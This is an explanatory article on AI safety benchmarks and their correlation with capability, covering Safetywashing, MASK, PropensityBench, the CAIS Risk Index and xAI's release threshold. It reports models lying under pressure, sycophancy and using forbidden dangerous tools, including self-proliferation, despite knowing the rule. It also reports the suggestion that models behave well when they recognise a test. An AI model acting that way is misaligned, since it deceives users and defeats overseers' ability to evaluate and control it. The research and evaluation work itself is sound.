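# AI safety benchmarks after the Safetywashing paper: separating safety from capabilities

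## The Safetywashing critique and the capabilities correlation

An AI safety benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule. It measures a property of an AI model that is related to harm, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, repeats stereotypes, tells the truth, or agrees with a user who is wrong. Capability benchmarks have the same form but measure knowledge and skill, for instance in mathematics or medicine. Developers publish both kinds of score when they release a model. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, more capable models will look safer even if nobody worked on their safety.

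In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ran dozens of open language models through safety and capability benchmarks. They found that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. The term is older, but the 2024 paper added a way to measure the problem. Scholl (2022) had proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in a blog post also called *Safetywashing*, and one reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

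The paper has two versions, a preprint from July 2024 and a revised text in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The method is essentially the same in both, but the models, the recommendations and some of the coefficients differ. Some coefficients even change sign.

### The capabilities score

The method starts from a table of scores $A$, with a row for each of $n$ models and a column for each of $m$ capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no benchmark dominates only because its scores vary widely. They then compute the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives an $m \times m$ matrix $C$.

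The next step is principal component analysis, a standard technique for compressing many columns into a few. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation among models. Its weights are the eigenvector $v$ of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$. The vector $Av$ gives each model's capabilities score, and $\lambda/m$ is the share of the total variance that the component explains.

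The NeurIPS version used $m = 14$ benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). The first component explained 71% of the variance among chat models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions and converse, and 72% among base models, which have not had that tuning. If the 14 benchmarks had been uncorrelated, the share would have been about 7%. The preprint gives the average correlation between two capability benchmarks as 0.675, which implies a similar share to the one observed. If every pair of 14 benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.675, $\lambda$ would be $1 + 13 \times 0.675 \approx 9.8$, or 70% of 14.

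In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper, a reader asked why the researchers hadn't just averaged the benchmarks. One researcher replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but suspected that a plain average would give very similar results. That seems likely because these benchmarks are so closely correlated.

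The capabilities score also rises with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Its correlation with the logarithm of compute was 0.96 for both base and chat models in the NeurIPS version. The preprint therefore reports most capabilities correlations alongside the corresponding correlation with training compute, and the two are usually close.

### The capabilities correlation

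The last step takes a safety benchmark, runs the same models on it, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between their safety scores and their capabilities scores. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the models. Rank them on each measure, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, X and Y, with ranks in brackets.

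| Model | Capabilities score | Score on X | $d^2$ for X | Score on Y | $d^2$ for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (1) | 81 (2) | 1 | 60 (3) | 4 |
| B | 2.5 (2) | 84 (1) | 1 | 48 (5) | 9 |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 70 (3) | 0 | 77 (1) | 4 |
| D | -2.0 (4) | 62 (4) | 0 | 71 (2) | 4 |
| E | -5.0 (5) | 55 (5) | 0 | 52 (4) | 1 |

For X the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. For Y they add up to 22, so $\rho = 1 - 132/120 = -0.10$. A developer could improve its score on benchmark X by training a more capable model, but that would not help on Y.

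Ren and colleagues orient every safety score so that higher means safer. A positive correlation then means that more capable models scored as safer, and a negative one means that they scored as less safe. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 0.40 as low. High correlations can be compared with the 0.675 between two capability benchmarks, but a closer comparison is each capability benchmark's correlation with the composite score. Among chat models, the preprint lists this as 0.83 for MMLU and 0.62 for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

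A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. If five models score between 90.1 and 90.5 on a safety benchmark, in the same order as their capabilities, $\rho$ is 1, yet nobody could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a safety breakthrough. A reader raised roughly this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and one of the researchers largely agreed, saying that a benchmark on which scores barely move with capability is usually less open to safetywashing, even at a high correlation. The researchers had kept using correlations because they wanted one standard measure across benchmarks.

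### What tracked capability in 2024 and what did not

The coefficients below come from the preprint and describe up to 26 open chat models of that time, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mixtral.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common human misconceptions, and developers often cited it as evidence of truthfulness. Its multiple-choice form had a capabilities correlation of 0.81, close to MMLU's 0.83, so it measured general capability about as well as MMLU did. When models wrote their own answers and another model judged them, the correlation was 0.33 for truth alone, which a model can satisfy by answering "I have no comment", and 0.73 for truth multiplied by informativeness. *Safetywashing* argues that "truthfulness" conflates accuracy (believing what is true) with honesty (stating what one believes), and that the usual benchmarks mostly measure accuracy.

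Ethics benchmarks split in a similar way. ETHICS, which measures whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations, had a capabilities correlation of 0.82. MACHIAVELLI, which scores power-seeking and other harmful conduct in game-like scenarios, had a correlation of -0.50 on its utility measure, and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had -0.67. The researchers used these results to distinguish knowledge (what a model knows or can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). For example, a model may know the right answer and still flatter the user. But they warned against relying on this distinction alone and insisted that the correlation be measured for each new propensity benchmark.

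MACHIAVELLI is a weak example because its correlations change sign between versions of the paper. Its three measures have correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 in the NeurIPS version and -0.46 to -0.53 in the preprint. Since the magnitudes are so similar, the change seems more likely to come from how the scores were oriented than from a new finding about the models, but neither version explains it. Sycophancy is a more reliable example. Its correlation was -0.73 in the NeurIPS version, which means that more capable models were more sycophantic, as in the preprint.

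Benchmarks in the same safety area could also correlate with capabilities in opposite directions. Adversarial robustness, for example, is performance on inputs that someone has crafted to cause failure. One benchmark for it, ANLI, tests language understanding with items selected because they fooled the models of the time, and its correlation with capabilities was 0.82. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, the correlations were between -0.28 and -0.43. The researchers concluded that verbal arguments about whether a research area "is really capabilities" predict these correlations badly, so the correlations have to be measured.

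### The Brier score and what it mixes together

The clearest case is calibration, because there algebra explains the gap. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Two common measures of this gave very different results. On MMLU, the Brier score correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.96, and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error at only 0.20. (Both are error measures, so the researchers reversed them to make higher mean better.)

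The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence $c$, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of them are right. The average squared gap is then

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Averaged over all confidence levels, the first term on the right is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term, the refinement term, does not contain $c$, so reporting confidence honestly cannot reduce it. For a model that is usually right, this term shrinks as accuracy rises.

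A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence has a calibration error of 0.10, but its Brier score is much better, at $0.01 + 0.0475 \approx 0.06$. Across models of different ability, the Brier score therefore mostly reflects accuracy. It still works well enough for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

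On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, however, RMS calibration error had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy, above the researchers' own threshold for "low". The correlation fell to -0.07 only after temperature tuning, a simple rescaling of the model's confidences. The NeurIPS version also reports a different result for the Brier score, a slight trend that the researchers interpret as calibration getting worse in more capable models. The decomposition still holds because it is algebraic, but the 0.96 figure comes from the preprint's data.

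### Recommendations, and why design rather than norms

The preprint ends with three recommendations:

1. New safety evaluations should report their capabilities correlation.
2. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that are decorrelated from capability.
3. Developers should not claim safety improvements without differential progress, meaning progress on safety beyond what added capability brings, and should not use highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety.

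The argument behind the second draws on Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that methods that can make use of growing compute overtake the rest. If scaling will improve a property anyway, safety researchers gain little by working on it and should focus on problems that scaling won't solve or will make worse.

Careful use could make a correlated benchmark harmless, for instance if people held the model fixed when comparing two safety techniques, but Ren and colleagues did not expect such norms to last. *Safetywashing* notes that early work on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, and that later work drifted away from them. It also cites BBQ, a social bias benchmark with an ambiguous part, in which the context does not settle the answer, and a disambiguated part, in which it does. The BBQ paper presented the disambiguated part as a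 question-answering foil for the ambiguous one. The disambiguated part had a capabilities correlation of 0.77, against -0.37 for the ambiguous part, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. As a benchmark becomes more popular, the temptation to improve the score by the easiest route grows. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted the control built into the metric, as it is in RMS calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to do this for honesty.

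The NeurIPS version frames the matter less as an accusation. Ren and colleagues there sort safety tasks into three classes:

- **Tasks that improve with scale.** Most of ETHICS belongs here, as does multiple-choice TruthfulQA.
- **Tasks that improve with tuning.** On a test of refusal to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was -0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models, so instruction tuning had turned capability from a liability into a help.
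- **Tasks that scaling leaves unsolved.** Sycophancy is one. Another is WMDP, a test on which a model scores as safer the less it knows about weapons, with correlations near -0.87 among chat models.

This version makes two recommendations instead of three: researchers should work on benchmarks with a low capabilities correlation, and they should develop safety methods that raise that correlation. These are compatible, despite appearing to conflict. The idea is that a good method ties the safety property to capability, so that later and larger models gain it without extra safety work and researchers can turn to other problems.

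### What the coefficient cannot settle

A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be too small to detect progress, or may measure something else entirely. For example, a benchmark of coin flips would have a capabilities correlation near zero. The 0.40 threshold also does not distinguish a coefficient near 0, which means that capability makes no consistent difference, from one near -0.9, which means that safety gets worse as capability grows.

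A high correlation with capabilities does not make a property unimportant. The NeurIPS version of *Safetywashing* acknowledges that measuring properties that improve with scale is still worthwhile, and that scaling may improve some of them without ever fully solving them. The criticism concerns benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

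The capabilities correlation also depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. When Ren and colleagues rebuilt the capabilities score from mathematics benchmarks alone, TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.61, and with knowledge benchmarks alone it was 0.86. The choice of models can matter far more. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that one safety score's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 on nine models to 0.16 on twenty.

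A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also pointed out a confounder. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work, so a positive correlation could reflect the history of the field rather than the content of the benchmark. The reader added that a benchmark's makers could lower the correlation by choosing models with heavy safety training. One of the researchers accepted that the correlations are not intrinsic or causal and may not persist in more capable models. He or she thought the method made most sense within a single class of models, or even a single family.

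## MASK: measuring honesty apart from accuracy

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is an honesty benchmark that grew out of the Safetywashing critique. The Center for AI Safety built it with the data company Scale AI. Six of its authors had also worked on *Safetywashing*, including Richard Ren, the lead author of both papers. Mazeika (2025) announced MASK that March in *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*. He repeated an objection from *Safetywashing* to developers' reports that their models are becoming more "truthful".

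Asking a model whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths gives it no reason to lie, so a wrong answer probably reflects a false belief. A model that answers correctly might still say the opposite if an employer's interests depended on it. Scores on such questions therefore mostly reflect what models know, which would explain why TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form tracked capability so closely in 2024. To detect lying, a test needs to give the model an incentive to lie and establish what it believes.

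### How the test works

Each MASK item centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, describes three steps:

1. The tester asks the model a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each. If those answers fit as well, the shared answer counts as the model's belief, $B$. Otherwise the model has no belief on that item.
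2. In a separate conversation, the model receives a pressure prompt, which a person has written to make honesty costly. The prompt might cast the model as a company's spokesperson and give it an image to protect. The model's reply supplies its statement, $S$.
3. Two other language models (GPT-4o for yes-or-no propositions and o3-mini for numbers) work out which answer each reply commits the model to. If $S = B$ the model was honest, and if $S \neq B$ it lied. A third category covers evasive replies and items without a belief.

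MASK measures accuracy separately, by comparing $B$ with the truth. If the poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 4% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. The model would be accurate but dishonest if it knew the rate was 11.4% and told a reporter 4%. The honesty score does not depend on the truth, so knowing more facts cannot directly raise it. Using RMS calibration error in place of the Brier score follows the same strategy of removing the knowledge term from the metric.

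The public set has 1,000 items, and Scale keeps another 500 private for its leaderboard. In 274 of the public items, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so the test skips the belief questions and treats the model as knowing those facts.

Whether $S \neq B$ amounts to lying is debatable, because the paper's definition also requires an intent to make the listener believe $S$, and none of the three steps measures intent. As a check, the researchers followed each GPT-4o response with a question, meant to remove the pressure, about whether that response had been true. Excluding evasive replies, the model's answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. Anthropic, which drew on MASK scenarios for a large collection of labelled lies, argues that something has gone wrong if a model contradicts under pressure what it says when asked neutrally and doubles down when challenged, whether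 or not this is called lying.

Some prompts also directly instruct the model to lie. By the paper's estimates, this is true of about 15% of the prompts about widely known facts and about half of those that ask for invented statistics. A model that follows instructions well, which is itself a capability, will look less honest on these prompts than one that follows them badly.

The labels also miss some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared them with a language model's verdicts on the whole transcript and found low agreement. In the items that supply the facts, this judge often found lies in Gemma 3 27B's answers where MASK had recorded honesty. MASK checks a single proposition, and a model can be truthful about it while lying about something else. According to the paper, this matters less when comparing models, since large differences between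 them should still show. That seems right, provided the undercount is similar across models.

### The correlation with compute

Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and -0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate, but also to lie more often under pressure. In a footnote to the announcement, Ren and colleagues said they were confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

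The third version of the paper (January 2026) still plots both scores against training compute. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of an independent replication, reproduces the figure. The trend line for honesty clearly slopes down, though the caption says only that scale "does not always deter intentional falsehoods".

These scaling results use compute instead of the capabilities score that *Safetywashing* recommended for new benchmarks. The difference would hardly matter for the open chat models of 2024, because the two measures were almost interchangeable for them. It matters more for closed models, whose training compute outsiders have to estimate, and for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from later training and from thinking longer when used.

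MASK's accuracy score is a rough substitute because it comes from a small knowledge test that every model in the study took. A reader of the announcement calculated a Pearson correlation of -0.72 between accuracy and honesty. That is a strong relationship for a benchmark meant to separate the two, although it would count as low by the threshold in *Safetywashing* because it is negative.

### No belief, no lie

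The main honesty score is $1 - P(\text{Lie})$, the share of items on which the model did not lie. Evasive answers therefore raise the score, and so do items on which the model has no consistent belief. The researchers also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so larger models gain less from items of the second kind, which complicates the scaling result.

Let $b$ be the share of items on which a model has a belief and $l$ the share of those on which it lies. The headline score is then

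$$H = 1 - bl.$$

Suppose two invented models are each tested on 100 items. The small model has beliefs on 50 items and lies on 25 of them, while the large one has beliefs on 90 and lies on 36. Their headline scores, the percentage of items without a lie, are 75 and 64. The small model is scored as more honest even though it lies in 50% of the cases where it has a belief, compared with 40% for the large model. To match the small model's score, the large one would have to lie on no more than 25 of its 90 items, or 28%.

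Items on which a model has no consistent belief count as "not a lie" for honesty and as "incorrect" for accuracy. Unstable answers therefore raise a model's honesty score and lower its accuracy score, which alone would produce some negative correlation between the two.

The paper's full results show how large the effect can be. The last two columns below are calculated from the others, and all figures are percentages.

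| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Headline score | Honest as share of honest + lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 73.1 | 87.0 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.5 | 46.9 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 72.6 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 21.2 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 32 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 63.0 | 23.2 | 37.0 | 18 |

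Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, has the best headline score of the 32 models in the results table. Grok 2 has the worst, 50 points lower, but the two models gave honest answers at about the same low rate. The gap comes almost entirely from items on which the Llama model evaded or had no stable belief.

Across those 32 models, the rank correlation with accuracy is -0.63 for the headline score and 0.03 for the share of explicitly honest answers. The second figure isn't a fair measure either, because a model needs a belief before it can state it honestly, which puts small models at a disadvantage. But it means that more knowledgeable models did not give fewer honest answers. They lied more often because they more often gave a definite answer that the test could compare with a belief.

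The researchers anticipated this objection. In an appendix, they dropped the items without a belief, and the correlation with compute was weaker but still negative. They also tried a stricter measure, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lied even once. On this measure, Llama 3.2 1B's lie rate rises from 13.0% to 35.6%, so its low rate was partly due to having only one chance to lie. The correlation with compute was again weaker, and it disappeared when the researchers combined the two changes. This result is a little less favourable than their announcement, which describes the variants in a footnote as "slightly weaker" but "still negative".

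The reader who calculated the -0.72 proposed another fix, the ratio in the last column of the table, which leaves out evasions and missing beliefs. Its correlation with accuracy was -0.57. One of the researchers replied that the team had been unsure whether it was fair to compare models after dropping different items for each, but considered a score without the no-belief items equally valid. The researcher preferred to keep evasions in the denominator because a model that always evades tells no lies. The researcher also conceded that MASK counts lies of omission as evasion, although they mislead the user too.

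In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta bases its discussion on the normalised score, which excludes no-belief items, because it considers that score more accurate and conservative. The choice of score changes how Code World Model (CWM) ranks against Qwen3-Coder. When users see only the final answer, CWM has a headline score of 52.6 and Qwen3-Coder 52.0, but their normalised scores are 44.8 and 48.4. These figures imply that CWM had no consistent belief on about 14% of items, roughly twice the share for Qwen3-Coder.

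Even the strictness of the belief check can change the headline score. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that a version of MASK in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, for a time applied a stricter check than the paper's. A stricter check leaves more items without a belief, which should make models look more honest. The guide to the Inspect version, also called *MASK*, advises users to keep every available summary of the results because compressed ones may obscure patterns. That advice seems sensible, since xAI later used the score as a release criterion.

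### The sign changes on later models

The forum post *Smarter models lie less* reached the opposite conclusion from the paper. It compared honesty scores from the MASK leaderboard with scores on three capability benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) and LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks). The post discusses Claude Sonnet 4, so it dates from late May 2025 at the earliest, at least two months after MASK's release.

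| Capability benchmark | Correlation with MASK [95% interval] | Models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 [-0.21, 0.50] | 28 | 0.32 [-0.05, 0.65] | 25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 [0.23, 0.70] | 26 | 0.58 [0.29, 0.75] | 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 [0.15, 0.71] | 24 | 0.59 [0.26, 0.78] | 22 |

The author singled out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it lied unusually often for a model of its ability. Dropping a model from a test after seeing the data is hard to justify, but the correlations were positive with it included.

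Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the paper. A rough 95% interval around -0.60 for 27 models runs from about -0.80 to -0.28, which does not overlap with any of the three intervals in the table. (All of these intervals are probably too narrow, since models from one developer are not independent data points.)

The choice of models seems to explain much of the difference. The paper's panel included models as small as half a billion parameters, while the leaderboard consists mostly of large ones. In the paper, 21 of the 32 models have an accuracy above 60%, and the other 11 are all below 54%. Among the 21, the rank correlation between accuracy and the headline score is 0.01. The negative correlation in the full table therefore depends on including the weakest models, which most often lack beliefs. Scale Labs puts the share of evasive and no-belief responses on the leaderboard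 at about 25 to 35%, whereas in the paper's table it reaches 73%. Because this share varies much less on the leaderboard, missing beliefs can distort the ranking less there.

That takes the correlation from clearly negative to about zero, so something else has to make it positive. The choice of capability measure matters to some extent. The three capability benchmarks gave coefficients from 0.15 to 0.52 on similar sets of models, and all three may reflect the reasoning ability of newer models more than training compute does. The way Scale collected the prompts may matter too, because its contributors wrote them adversarially against a list of 2024 models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Prompts that worked on those models could easily work less well on their successors.

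Developers may also have trained later models to be more honest, or to do well on tests like MASK. Scores on the leaderboard seem to depend heavily on the developer. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 and Claude Opus 4 scored 88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 53, though all four were strong models at the time. Anthropic's more capable models were not always more honest, since the older Claude 3 Opus scored 79 and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72. A panel with many recent Claude models will tend to show a positive correlation between capability and honesty, but one with many Gemini and DeepSeek models may not.

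*Smarter models lie less* uses the headline score because the leaderboard publishes no other, which its author complained about. If newer models had become more evasive, their scores would have risen without any gain in honesty. The author also suggested that more capable models may recognise the scenarios as fictional and behave well because they are being tested.

The question still seems open after the 2026 replication, which added seven recent frontier models to the paper's plot. Accuracy continued to rise with compute, and most of the new models fell on or below the paper's downward trend for honesty. Two were much more honest than the trend predicts and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview does not name them or give their scores, and its author had to estimate training compute for the closed models. If the pattern holds, the positive correlation of 2025 was not the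 start of a general improvement in honesty as models become more capable.

Experiments on a single model don't depend on which models are in the panel. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B during text generation and raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Meta raised CWM's normalised score by 12 points with a system prompt that told the model to reason through any conflict between its instructions and its knowledge. Neither intervention taught the model new facts, so these gains are better evidence than any of the correlations across models that MASK measures something other than knowledge. However, some of the steering gain could be evasion rather than honesty. The steering paper describes its score as the fraction of honest answers, but the 53.6% baseline is close to this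 model's headline score in the original MASK results (54.7%) and far from its share of explicitly honest answers (24.5%), so the score may count evasive answers as honest.

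## PropensityBench, the CAIS Risk Index and xAI's release threshold

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will use a dangerous tool when it has one. The paper found almost no correlation between models' safety on this test and a popular rating of their general quality, and concluded that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. The test's design gives some reason to believe this, but the correlation adds very little evidence because it covers only 12 models.

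### How PropensityBench isolates propensity

Each PropensityBench scenario gives the model a job in a simulated workplace and two tools for doing it, a safe one and one that uses a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model can finish the job only by breaking the rule. If the model doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure, such as a closer deadline or a demand from a more senior manager. The PropensityScore is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four domains.

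The forbidden tool needs no inputs, so a model can misuse it without knowing anything about pathogens or hacking. Some skill could still matter, because the safe tool does need inputs, which the model has to collect with other tools. A model that struggles to collect them might use the forbidden tool because it is easier.

Two results support the design without any comparison between strong and weak models. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they acknowledged in more than 99% of scenarios that the tool was off limits. They still used it in anything from 10.5% of scenarios (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the failures. The researchers also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping its function and the warnings the same. The PropensityScore of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although its capabilities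 had not changed. (This also means that the score depends heavily on a detail of wording.)

### What 12 models can support

To compare models, Sehwag and colleagues defined safety as 100 minus the PropensityScore. Its Pearson correlation with LMArena Elo was about 0.10. Fisher's transformation gives a rough confidence interval for such a coefficient. It converts $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

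which has an approximately normal distribution with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here $z$ is 0.100 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.333$. The 95% interval for $z$ is therefore $0.100 \pm 0.653$, or -0.553 to 0.754, and converting the ends back gives a correlation between -0.50 and 0.64.

That range includes a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer, a fairly strong tendency in the other direction, and no relationship at all. "We could not detect a relationship" would be a fair summary, but "largely decoupled" claims more than the data can show. With 12 models, a coefficient has to reach about 0.57 before its interval excludes zero. If the true value is near 0.10, it would take about 40 models to rule out 0.40, the level below which *Safetywashing* counts a correlation as low. (A figure caption in the paper describes the 0.10 as a correlation with the PropensityScore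 itself, which would reverse the sign. At this sample size it hardly matters.)

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 12 models come from only five developers. All three Gemini models have PropensityScores between 68% and 79%, while OpenAI's four range from 10.5% to 46.1%. Such differences between developers could hide a relationship within each family. Llama 3.1 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B (55.4% against 66.5%), and o3 did much better than the older GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller 2.5 Flash. Pooling these families could easily produce a coefficient near zero.

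Elo is also an imperfect measure of capability. LMArena calculates it from the votes of people who see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Voters may reward a pleasant style as well as skill, and they may dislike refusals, in which case the rating partly reflects safety behaviour. Noise in the ratings also pulls correlations towards zero, which makes it easier to find that a benchmark is "decoupled" from capability. For example, if Elo had a correlation of 0.8 with true capability and the rest of its variation were unrelated noise, a true correlation of 0.50 between capability and safety would appear as 0.40.

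Like the makers of MASK, Sehwag and colleagues did not use the composite capabilities score that *Safetywashing* recommended.

| Benchmark | Yardstick | Models | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Training compute | 27 | -0.60 | -0.80 to -0.28 |
| PropensityBench | LMArena Elo | 12 | 0.10 | -0.50 to 0.64 |

Two examples are too few to show how common the practice is, and these two are not very independent because Scale AI staff worked on both benchmarks. The PropensityBench paper does not cite *Safetywashing*, so the correlation it reports may not be a response to the recommendation.

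### The CAIS Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where most of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, took another approach in late 2025. It launched a dashboard with separate rankings for risk and capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests that make up the Risk Index:

- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is for answering biology questions that could serve harmful ends.
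- Agent Red Teaming measures resistance to jailbreaks.
- The miscalibration measure for Humanity's Last Exam compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on very hard academic questions.
- MASK measures lying under pressure.
- MACHIAVELLI measures deception and other strategic misconduct in text-based scenarios.
- TextQuests Harm measures harmful actions in text adventure games.

The index is the average of the six scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Two separate indices measure text and vision capabilities, each the average of five benchmarks.

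This layout makes it hard for a developer to pass off a higher capability score as a safety gain, and it lets readers see where the rankings disagree. Models of similar capability can differ greatly in measured risk. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability indices but ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on the capability indices and had the best risk score, 33.6.

But two models are weak evidence about the whole ranking. The newsletter gives no correlation between the Risk Index and either capability index. That omission is a little surprising from CAIS, which runs all the tests itself and so had the data to compute the correlation. One reader commented that the index showed alignment declining as models scale. The newsletter reports no such trend, and publishing the correlation would have helped settle whether there is one.

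Separate rankings also don't guarantee that the risk scores are independent of capability. Miscalibration, for example, is measured by RMS calibration error, which is less tied to accuracy than the Brier score but still depends on the gap between a model's confidence and its success rate. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence. If it gets 5% of a very hard exam right, its calibration error is 0.85. If a later version gets 45% right and still always reports 90% confidence, the error falls to 0.45. The risk score improves only because the model knows more of the exam material.

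xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses the same measure. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam falls from 0.58 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the single-agent version of Grok 4.20. The card does not give accuracy on the exam alongside, so a reader cannot tell how much of the fall came from lower confidence and how much from better answers.

Averaging can also hide correlations with capability. If one risk score falls from 60 to 40 as models become more capable while another rises from 40 to 60, their average stays at 50, so the average is uncorrelated with capability even though both scores are correlated with it. A correlation for each of the six tests would therefore be more useful than one for the index. Equal weights also imply that ten points less lying on MASK makes up for ten points more help with dangerous virology, which few people would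 accept as a judgement about risk.

### MASK as a condition of release

xAI gave MASK a more consequential role. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK a condition for deploying a model. This was its only numerical threshold for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. xAI argued that a propensity to deceive could make such an outcome more likely.

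xAI's threshold was lenient enough that GPT-4o, which lied on almost half of the items in the original MASK results, would have passed. xAI also kept MASK's headline scoring, so a model could pass by evading questions.

The rates that xAI has published since then come from three versions of the test.

| Model | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Not stated | 71.9% |
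| Grok 4.1, without and with thinking | Original | 46% and 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | "Modified" | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | "Rectified" | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | "Rectified" | 1.90% |

The figure for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the model's card. xAI released the model about a week after publishing the framework, even though it was far over the limit. In the quoted passages, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule contained no exception for either case. The first argument is reasonable as an assessment of risk, since a dishonest model is less dangerous if it is less capable. But xAI let low capability excuse a bad propensity score, which a fixed threshold on propensity does not allow.

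Grok 4.1 was barely under the limit, with a rate of 49%. The test had 1,000 questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), so the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about three percentage points. Another set of similar questions could have put the model over the limit. xAI also wrote in the card that training the model to be honest reduced its lying, presumably compared with the same model before this training, because Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

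### Separate from capability, but relevant to the risk?

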